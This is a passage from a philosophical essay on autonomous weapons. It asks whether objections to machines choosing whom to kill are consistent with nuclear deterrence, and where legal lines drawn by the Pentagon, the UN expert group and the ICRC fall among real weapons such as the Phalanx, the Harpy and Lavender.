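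A defender of the distinction could reply that drones would deter less well than nuclear weapons. Leaders have usually been too frightened of nuclear war to test a nuclear threat, but they might invade a country defended by drones, as they have often invaded countries defended by tanks and artillery. The defending country would then probably use its drones. This worry is reasonable, but it has the odd implication that autonomous weapons would be easier to justify if they were more terrifying, since fewer enemies would then test the threat.

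### Is it enough that a person decides?

As far as outsiders know, every nuclear-armed state leaves the final launch decision to people. If the special wrong of autonomous killing is that no person chooses who dies, a defender of deterrence can say that a leader who orders a city destroyed does not commit that wrong, even if she commits others.

The commander who launches an autonomous drone also makes a decision, so this defence depends on the contested claim that choosing a category of soldiers differs from choosing everyone in a city. Even if that claim is right, deterrence is hard to reconcile with the reasons people give for wanting a human to decide.

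One of those reasons is that a human can refuse. The sniper can see how young the corporal is and lower his rifle. A nuclear strategist wants the enemy to believe that nobody will refuse. McMahan says that armed forces must select people in the nuclear chain of command partly for their willingness to obey, and train them to fire when ordered. The more reliably they obey, the less it matters that they are human. Someone who objects to drones because they can't show mercy, but supports a firm nuclear deterrent, is relying on officers who are capable of mercy but trained not to show it.

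She might answer that deterrence doesn't need so much certainty. The New York Review of Books mentions the view that nuclear weapons deter simply by existing, since neither side can be sure what the other would do. If so, a country can let its leaders and officers hold back at the last moment, even though this makes its threat slightly less convincing. This seems the most attractive way to combine deterrence with a belief in human control.

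The objection to machines deciding whom to kill doesn't rule out the small country's 50,000 drones while they remain in storage, because no machine has decided anything yet. Someone could argue that the country already intends to let machines choose their victims and that this intention is wrong, but she would be relying on the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which also counts against nuclear deterrence. She could consistently insist that an officer approve each of the drones' targets, but then the drones would no longer be autonomous weapons.

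### Are the stakes of deterrence high enough?

The third defence is that nuclear deterrence may prevent wars that would kill millions, while an army that gives up autonomous weapons loses only some speed and convenience. This defence is closest to what Walzer and Kavka had in mind.

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons would face a 2% chance each year of a war that killed 1 million people. With nuclear weapons, the chance falls to 0.5%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points means 15,000 fewer expected deaths a year. But the weapons also add some chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people. That risk would cancel out the expected lives saved if it were 15,000 divided by 100 million, which is 0.015% a year, or about once in 6,700 years.

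| Added yearly chance of nuclear war | Expected deaths a year from nuclear war | Overall effect of deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 5,000 | 10,000 fewer expected deaths a year |
| 0.015% | 15,000 | No difference |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 35,000 more expected deaths a year |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The world has gone about 80 years without a second nuclear war, but that is weak evidence about risks this small. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 0.015%, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be about 99%. If the yearly chance were 0.15%, far above the break-even point, the chance of avoiding one would still be about 89%.

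The sum also counts only deaths. As McMahan says, it is hard to compare lives with a country's freedom. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), he remarks that people's views tend to depend on what they fear most. During the Cold War, people tended to oppose nuclear weapons if they feared nuclear war more than the Soviet Union, and to support them if they feared the Soviet Union more.

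In this example, the nuclear war would kill 100 times as many people as the war that deterrence prevents. Kavka's 1978 argument doesn't apply here, because it covers only cases where retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the attack or less. His later restatement, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, also takes probabilities into account, so it could allow a small enough risk of a much larger disaster.

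Now suppose autonomous drones gave the country the same protection, and the worst they might do is start a battle by mistake that would kill 100,000 people. They would still prevent 15,000 expected deaths a year, so the break-even annual chance of a mistaken battle is 15,000 divided by 100,000, or 15%. That is 1,000 times the risk the country could tolerate with nuclear weapons. Drones would probably deter war much less effectively, but they could still save lives on balance. If they cut the annual chance of war only from 2% to 1.9%, they would prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than the mistaken battle would cause as long as its annual chance stayed below 1%.

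Anyone who defends nuclear deterrence with this kind of calculation therefore needs another reason to reject autonomous weapons. They could argue, following Lewis, that there is a better way to deter the enemy, since crews could operate most of the same drones. They could also argue that nuclear weapons are hard to make, so accepting them in nine countries doesn't mean accepting them everywhere, while cheap drones would spread to armies and militias around the world. These are good reasons and may be enough in practice, but they concern effects and could stop applying. If an enemy jammed every radio link, for example, a country might be able to defend itself only with autonomous weapons.

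Alternatively, she could say that letting a machine choose a victim is wrong whatever the benefit. Her two positions would then be consistent, but they imply strange priorities that few people who think seriously about both issues would share. She would never let a drone choose to kill one soldier whom the laws of war allow her army to kill, yet she would accept a real risk of killing millions of civilians if the expected benefits outweighed it.

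She could avoid this by saying that nobody may ever use either weapon, though a government may threaten to. But then she would have to allow autonomous weapons for deterrence too.

The remaining possibility is to treat autonomous killing as a special wrong that a large enough benefit could outweigh. A defender of deterrence can then say that preventing a great war is a large enough benefit and that saving the cost of some drone pilots isn't. This view is sensible, and most people who accept deterrence could hold it without much difficulty. But it means giving up the claim that autonomous killing must never be done. A country that faced conquest and could save itself only with autonomous weapons would have the same kind of excuse that nuclear powers have claimed for decades.

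### When a machine does the retaliating

Kavka mentions that strategists have considered handing retaliation to machines, because an enemy who doubts that a leader would retaliate might not doubt that a computer would. This would also help with his second paradox. A good leader can't sincerely intend to kill millions of innocent people, but she might be able to switch on a machine that would kill them if her country were attacked, hoping it never does. She would keep her character intact but lose any chance to change her mind.

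The American strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War*, published in 1960. He imagined a doomsday machine, a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. In theory it would be an excellent deterrent, since nobody could hope to attack and survive. Kahn rejected it, complaining that a failure would kill too many people and kill them too automatically, with no opportunity for anyone to intervene. The first complaint is about effects, and the second could be too, if he wanted people to intervene only because they might prevent a mistake.

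The Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, the leaders had to activate it in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions and for contact with the military command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, the authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners considered a version with no crew but decided against it.

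Yarynich thought Perimeter made the world safer. A leader warned of incoming missiles might otherwise feel that he had to fire within minutes or lose the chance. With Perimeter in place, he could wait to see whether the warning was real, knowing that retaliation would follow if it was. If Yarynich was right, some automation reduced the danger of accidental war, and people who judge weapons only by their effects should welcome it.

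Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is still the best-known example used to argue for keeping people involved. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its new satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, and he reported a false alarm, although he was not certain. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. It later turned out that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

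Petrov was right, and the world was lucky to have him on duty. A programmer could have given a computer the same rule, to distrust any report of a very small attack that radar didn't confirm, but nobody could have written a rule in advance for every mistake the satellites might make. Petrov noticed that the situation made no sense, which is a useful ability when a system fails in a way its designers didn't foresee. But people also misjudge, and a more nervous officer might have reported the false alarm as a real attack. That officer's superiors could still have doubted the report, so it is unclear how close the world came to war.

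Since then, some nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar take statements like these as evidence that nuclear-armed states prefer to keep AI out of launch authority. The UN General Assembly called for something similar in a December 2025 resolution, though many states abstained.

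None of these commitments is legally binding, and outsiders can't easily check whether a government has kept its word. The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that detect an attack or advise a president how to respond. The satellites that misled Petrov would have been allowed under it, because he and his superiors still had to decide what to do. A president with ten minutes to decide and a computer that reports incoming missiles with 99% confidence would formally be in control too, but she might find it very hard to disagree with it.

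The United States has accepted human control over nuclear launches but opposes a treaty that would require it whenever a weapon selects a soldier as a target. This position makes sense if the worry is accidents, because a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, while a mistaken drone strike usually kills a few people. It makes less sense if the worry is that a machine should not decide who dies, since that objection also applies when the target is a single soldier. Biden and Xi did not say which worry led them to agree on human control of nuclear launches.

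## Where would the line run among real weapons?

Anyone who wants to forbid machines to choose whom to kill has to say which machines. Armed forces were using weapons that strike without a final human decision long before anyone campaigned against killer robots, and some sceptics think this defeats the objection of principle. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Landmines, ship-defence guns and radar-hunting munitions all strike without a final human decision, and most people accept at least some of them.
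2. A broad definition of autonomous killing covers these weapons, so anyone who condemns autonomous killing must condemn weapons that hardly anyone minds.
3. A definition narrow enough to leave them out will also leave out many of the weapons people fear, or will depend on technical details that can't matter morally.
4. Therefore, no line among real weapons matches the moral line.

Horowitz (2016) writes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that if a homing munition "selects and engages" its target, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. He finds the extremes easy to classify. An unguided bomb from a 1940s bomber is not autonomous, and a drone that decides by algorithm whom to hunt is. But he sees a "vast and murky gulf" between them. He adds that nearly everyone in the debate, including the campaigners, agrees that the weapons at issue differ fundamentally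 from those in use today, though this agreement doesn't establish what the difference is.

### How each weapon picks its target

A pressure-triggered landmine has the simplest target profile, a weight. It explodes when something presses hard enough on its plate. The soldier who buries it chooses the place but not who steps there, and the mine may still work decades after the war ends.

The Phalanx, by contrast, works for seconds at a time. Its radar tracks objects flying near the ship, and its computer classifies them as threats or not by their speed and course. Horowitz explains that with guns of this type, an operator normally identifies the incoming missile or aircraft and fires. The crew switches to automatic mode when too many threats arrive at once for people to handle, and can override the gun if something goes wrong. More than two dozen armed forces have such guns, and he knows of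 no opposition to them.

The Harpy matches radar signals against its library, so its operator chooses a type of radar and an area but not a particular radar. Horowitz says it would destroy the radar whether the radar was on a military base or on top of a school. He still thinks the Harpy is fairly predictable because its algorithm is simple.

Jamming in Ukraine has created a demand for drones that can finish an attack alone. A pilot flying by video finds a truck and marks it on the screen, and if the radio link fails, software keeps the truck in view and steers the drone into it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a "last mile" module of this kind from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones, which claims that the module works even against moving targets. With such drones, a person still chooses the specific target. With the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, the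 pilot similarly picks out a distant aircraft on radar, fires, and leaves the missile to find it.

However, similar software can also choose the target, within limits that people set in advance. Suppose the truck disappears behind a barn and the drone locks on to a different truck. Nobody chose the second truck, and the pilot may never learn that the drone switched.

A drone that searches an area for people, like the one that killed the corporal, goes further because nobody has to choose an individual target first. Real cases are hard to establish because, as Anews notes, public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular strike. In 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that forces in Libya had used drones such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had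 selected a person by itself, and the manufacturer said that an operator must order an attack.

Decision-support systems only recommend human targets, but they can do so faster than anyone can think about each one. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 in an hour.

### Zaporizhzhia and Gaza

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. A New York Times investigation, relayed in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), found that operators had directed the drone to the station and software had then selected what to hit, apparently some propane tanks. The wreckage contained an Nvidia computer and software that seemed to recognise targets visually.

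The findings come from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. Recovered software can show what a drone was able to do, but it is harder to prove from wreckage that nobody was watching the video and confirming the target. Even if the account is right, the case is not a clear example of autonomous killing, because the software chose an object, not a person, and people had already chosen the petrol station. Unless the site was a military target, their choice was the worse one, and the attack would have been no better if a pilot had picked out the station's tanks.

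The best-known case from Gaza involves Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets. As Wood and colleagues describe it, Lavender gives each person a risk score based on data such as phone calls, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, early in the war, officers had often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that he was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

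The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Israel also says that a person must approve every strike proposed by Habsora, often called the Gospel in English.

Both sides agree that a person approved the strikes but disagree about what the approval involved. One way to find out would be to check how often officers rejected proposals, but outsiders don't have those records. If about one proposal in ten was wrong, officers who checked properly should have rejected about 100 of every 1,000. If they rejected almost none, their approval was nominal, even though a human was formally "in the loop".

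### Three possible lines

People who want rules for autonomous weapons have proposed three main places to draw the line. The rules could forbid weapons that attack without human intervention after activation, weapons that lack meaningful human control, or only weapons that select people as targets without human intervention. The third rule has to include "without human intervention" because it would otherwise forbid rifles too.

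| Weapon | No human intervention after activation | No meaningful human control | Selects people without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-triggered anti-personnel mine | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Forbidden, although the crew can override it | Probably allowed | Allowed against missiles |
| Harpy | Forbidden | Depends on the area and the length of the search | Allowed, although the radar's crew may die |
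| Drone that homes in on a target its operator chose | Allowed | Allowed, if it keeps to that target | Allowed, even if the target is a person |
| Drone that searches an area for people | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, except in a very limited search | Forbidden |
| Decision-support system whose proposals a person approves in seconds | Allowed | Forbidden, if the approval is nominal | Allowed |

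The sceptics' argument applies directly to the first line. That line forbids a gun that protects sailors from missiles, but allows a system that might propose hundreds of people a day as targets to an officer who barely looks at them. It is in the wrong place if the moral concern is that nobody thinks before killing someone.

Meaningful human control seems closer to what people care about, since it covers nominal approval as well as full autonomy, but it is difficult to apply. The third line is clearer. It does not cover the Phalanx or the officer who approves everything, and it treats a radar crew's deaths differently from the corporal's.

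### How much control is meaningful?

The NGO Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 because a person can be present without controlling anything. The usual conditions are that the person understands the use of force, directs it and can stop it. These are reasonable but become awkward if treated as absolute.

A gunner cannot stop a shell in flight, so if meaningful control always required the ability to stop a weapon, gunners would not have meaningful control over ordinary artillery. Control probably depends on how much could change before the weapon strikes, as the chance of mercy does. Horowitz imagines future missiles that loiter for days and travel around the world looking for particular people or ships. The commander of such a missile would know very little about the circumstances in which it attacked.

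The corporal's commander could limit her drone in the same way. Suppose she has just watched enemy soldiers enter an isolated trench and sends the drone to search only that trench for three minutes. She knows almost as much about the attack as the gunner does. If she sends it to search 100 square kilometres for six hours, she knows much less. There is no obvious point between these two searches at which her control stops being meaningful.

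Time spent deciding is also an imperfect guide to whether someone has exercised real judgement. A soldier who sees a tank turn its gun towards him may need only two seconds to make a sound decision. An officer who stares at a risk score for ten minutes without seeing the evidence behind it may have made no real judgement. She needs relevant information and a realistic chance to refuse, not just more time.

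Wood and colleagues think target-recommending software may allow people to "offload the morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets". They consider this danger less likely with autonomous weapons, whose main risks are different. That is plausible, because the planners of a Harpy attack know that nobody will check the target after launch, which gives them a reason to think carefully beforehand. An officer who expects the software to be right may feel that the thinking has already been done.

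The standard is imprecise, but it gives a court or a military inquiry sensible questions to ask about an attack. It is less useful to an engineer deciding whether she may build a particular weapon, because the answer often depends on how somebody will use it.

### The official wordings

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, distinguishes weapons mainly by who selects the target. Under the 2012 version, which Horowitz quotes, a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The January 2023 revision kept this basic distinction.

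The boundary depends partly on how a weapon is used. The directive counts some homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided their users take steps to ensure that only the chosen targets are likely to be in view. A military could therefore meet this condition with a missile over open sea but struggle to meet it with the same missile in a crowded harbour.

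The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sends many proposed weapons to senior officials for review. The 2023 version exempts from this review supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden attacks, but only if they target equipment. The Pentagon therefore takes more care over machines that target people, but doesn't forbid them.

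The governmental experts adopted a different test in Geneva in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said before the adoption that the definition depends on what a weapon can do. The group had considered but not adopted wordings based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A ship-defence gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count as autonomous even if its crew normally selects the targets. So would a drone that can search for people, even if its pilot prefers to choose them.

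The chair also explained how the definition applies to groups of targets. If the people planning or carrying out an attack have identified a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation, they have determined the target themselves. If they specify only a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

On this understanding, someone who chooses "those ten tanks on the bridge road" has chosen a target, but someone who chooses "radars of this type" has not. This suggests an answer to the earlier question about nuclear weapons. A leader who orders a strike on a city has chosen an actual group of people, while a commander who loads a target profile has only described people who may or may not be there.

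However, a missile fired at those ten tanks may still determine which tank it hits. Its user chose the formation, but nobody chose the three or four people who die. If the special wrong is that no person chose these particular victims, using the missile involves the same wrong, even though the experts' definition seems to exclude it. The definition may be a good one for a treaty, but it doesn't capture the moral objection as it applies to individual victims.

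The adopted elements also require human control. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also suggested more concrete measures, including limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a ban on letting the weapon significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

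Governments differed in how they understood the final wording. The legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia's delegate repeated that each state should choose its own form of control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

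Some of the text also changed for diplomatic reasons. The day before the adoption, the chair presented a draft without an earlier paragraph about manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he had removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken existing duties. Removing the paragraph was a sensible way to reach agreement among 128 parties, but it does not show where the moral line lies.

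### The Red Cross and the landmine

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would also ban those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any others whose target profile represents people. The remaining autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature.

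It explains the second restriction with the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. A tank's status rarely changes, but the bus may be a lawful target while it carries the soldiers and stops being one when they leave. A weapon that still has the bus in its target profile could then kill a busload of civilians.

The Zaporizhzhia attack shows why the ICRC's proposal needs both restrictions. If the drone was looking for propane tanks, a ban on targeting people would not have covered the attack, but the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would have, because petrol stations and propane tanks are normally civilian.

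Most of the reasons in the working paper concern effects. Besides its familiar worry about civilians and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire such weapons. But a post on the ICRC's law blog after the November conference states the objection of principle in its title, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), and calls for governments to return to a specific ban on weapons that target people.

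The words "presence, proximity or contact" closely follow the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. On its face, the ICRC's description fits a mine as well as an advanced drone. More than 160 states joined that treaty, which counts against the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that mines show people have always accepted automatic killing. A campaigner whose principle also condemns landmines may accept that result because she already opposed them.

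The American Claymore mine fires steel balls in one direction. The treaty forbids rigging it to explode when somebody touches a tripwire, but allows a soldier who is watching the path to set it off. The injuries could be identical in both cases, so governments have already accepted a rule that depends on whether a soldier or the victim triggers the weapon.

This is the best precedent for the kind of line critics of autonomous weapons want, but it doesn't prove that governments shared the critics' reason. Governments had good practical reasons for the rule, because a soldier watching the path can spare a child and take the Claymore with him when he leaves. The treaty also bans mines that switch themselves off after a few days, although these pose less danger to civilians. Perhaps negotiators thought a ban without exceptions would be easier to enforce.

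The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after deciding that they might need mines against a Russian invasion. The governments that withdrew treated the ban as a rule they could give up when the danger seemed great enough, rather than a moral line they must never cross. Their withdrawal does not show that mines are harmless or that the treaty was a mistake.

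The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, including those that explode without a human decision and kill everyone in a truck. The landmine precedent therefore better supports a special rule for weapons that target people than a rule against every automatic weapon that kills them.

### Is a blurred line still a line?

Defenders of the moral line can reply that a difference may be real even if its boundary is blurred. Day differs from night, though nobody can name the second at which one becomes the other. Similarly, we may be unsure whether a drone that searches one trench for three minutes crosses the line, but sure that a drone hunting people across a province for a week does.

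This is a reply to anyone who thinks that a few borderline weapons make the distinction meaningless, but it also suggests that the wrong comes in degrees. If three minutes of searching is only slightly worse than firing a shell, and each extra minute makes it slightly worse again, there may be no sharp point at which autonomous killing becomes absolutely forbidden. A defender of an absolute rule could insist that the point exists even though we can't find it. She would then have to accept that one extra second could turn a permissible attack into one that no benefit could justify, which is hard to believe.

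The reply also doesn't answer part of the sceptics' argument. In automatic mode, the Phalanx is clearly a weapon that can attack without human intervention, yet hardly anyone objects to it. Many people do object to an officer approving every strike a system proposes, even though the officer clearly intervenes before each one. A sharper definition would not solve this problem, because both cases are already clear and the definition sorts weapons by the wrong feature.

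Defenders can say that a rule doesn't need to match morality exactly. There is no moral difference between driving at 50 kilometres an hour and at 51, but a town still needs a speed limit. Governments could likewise agree that no autonomous weapon may target people, even if a few such attacks would be morally acceptable. Commanders under pressure would find it easier to follow this rule than to judge whether their control was meaningful enough, and armies would have less reason to suspect each other of bending it.

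That is a good argument for a treaty, but it doesn't show that everyone who breaks the treaty commits the special wrong. A driver who goes slightly over the limit on an empty road breaks a useful law without doing what makes dangerous driving wrong. Similarly, the commander who searches the isolated trench might break a ban without wronging the corporal any more than the gunner would.

A treaty can also define a weapon without forbidding it. In a statement to the Geneva group in September 2025, Stop Killer Robots urged governments to keep a broad definition of autonomous weapons and set out prohibitions and duties within it. Under this approach, the Phalanx could count as an autonomous weapon and face only some rules about supervision, while a drone that hunts people could be illegal. This answers much of the sceptics' second step, since calling a weapon autonomous would no longer mean condemning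 it.

But a narrower ban needs its own justification. If the Phalanx is acceptable because it attacks missiles, the objection must be to machines that select people as targets, rather than to all machines that select targets. Most people who object on principle would probably agree, because they do not think a missile can be wronged.

### Does the legal line match the moral one?

The ICRC's two restrictions make a workable line. A weapons inspector could more easily check whether a target profile describes people or tanks than judge whether an officer's control had been meaningful. Armies could still cheat, as with any limit on software, but soldiers and engineers would understand the rule.

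The result is stranger morally. Suppose the corporal finishes his delivery and climbs into an army truck. While he was walking to the trench, the ban protected him from a drone searching for armed people in uniform. Once he is in the truck, the ban allows a drone searching for military trucks to attack, if the truck counts as military by nature. He will then die without anyone having chosen him, and the ban will have made no difference to how much thought a human being gives to his death.

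From the corporal's point of view, it would be odd to think that only the first attack violates his dignity. One could argue that the second drone is more respectful because it selects the truck he happens to be in, rather than classifying him as a person to kill. But the commander knows that army trucks usually have people in them, and killing those people may be part of her aim.

The difference makes much better sense as a way to prevent mistakes, since army trucks are easier to classify than people. That is a strong reason to draw the legal line around weapons that target people, but it would weaken if machines became very good at recognising surrender and injury.

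A law that followed the objection of principle more closely would have to forbid every weapon that leaves the choice of its human victims to a machine, even if the machine targets the vehicle they are in. It would rule out the Harpy when the radar it attacks has a crew, and many mines against vehicles and ships. It would allow the Phalanx to shoot down a missile, but not a crewed aircraft. It would also have to cover officers who approve strikes without considering them, although no machine fires by itself in that case. Someone could consistently support such a law, but it would require armies to give up weapons that most supporters of a treaty are willing to let them keep.
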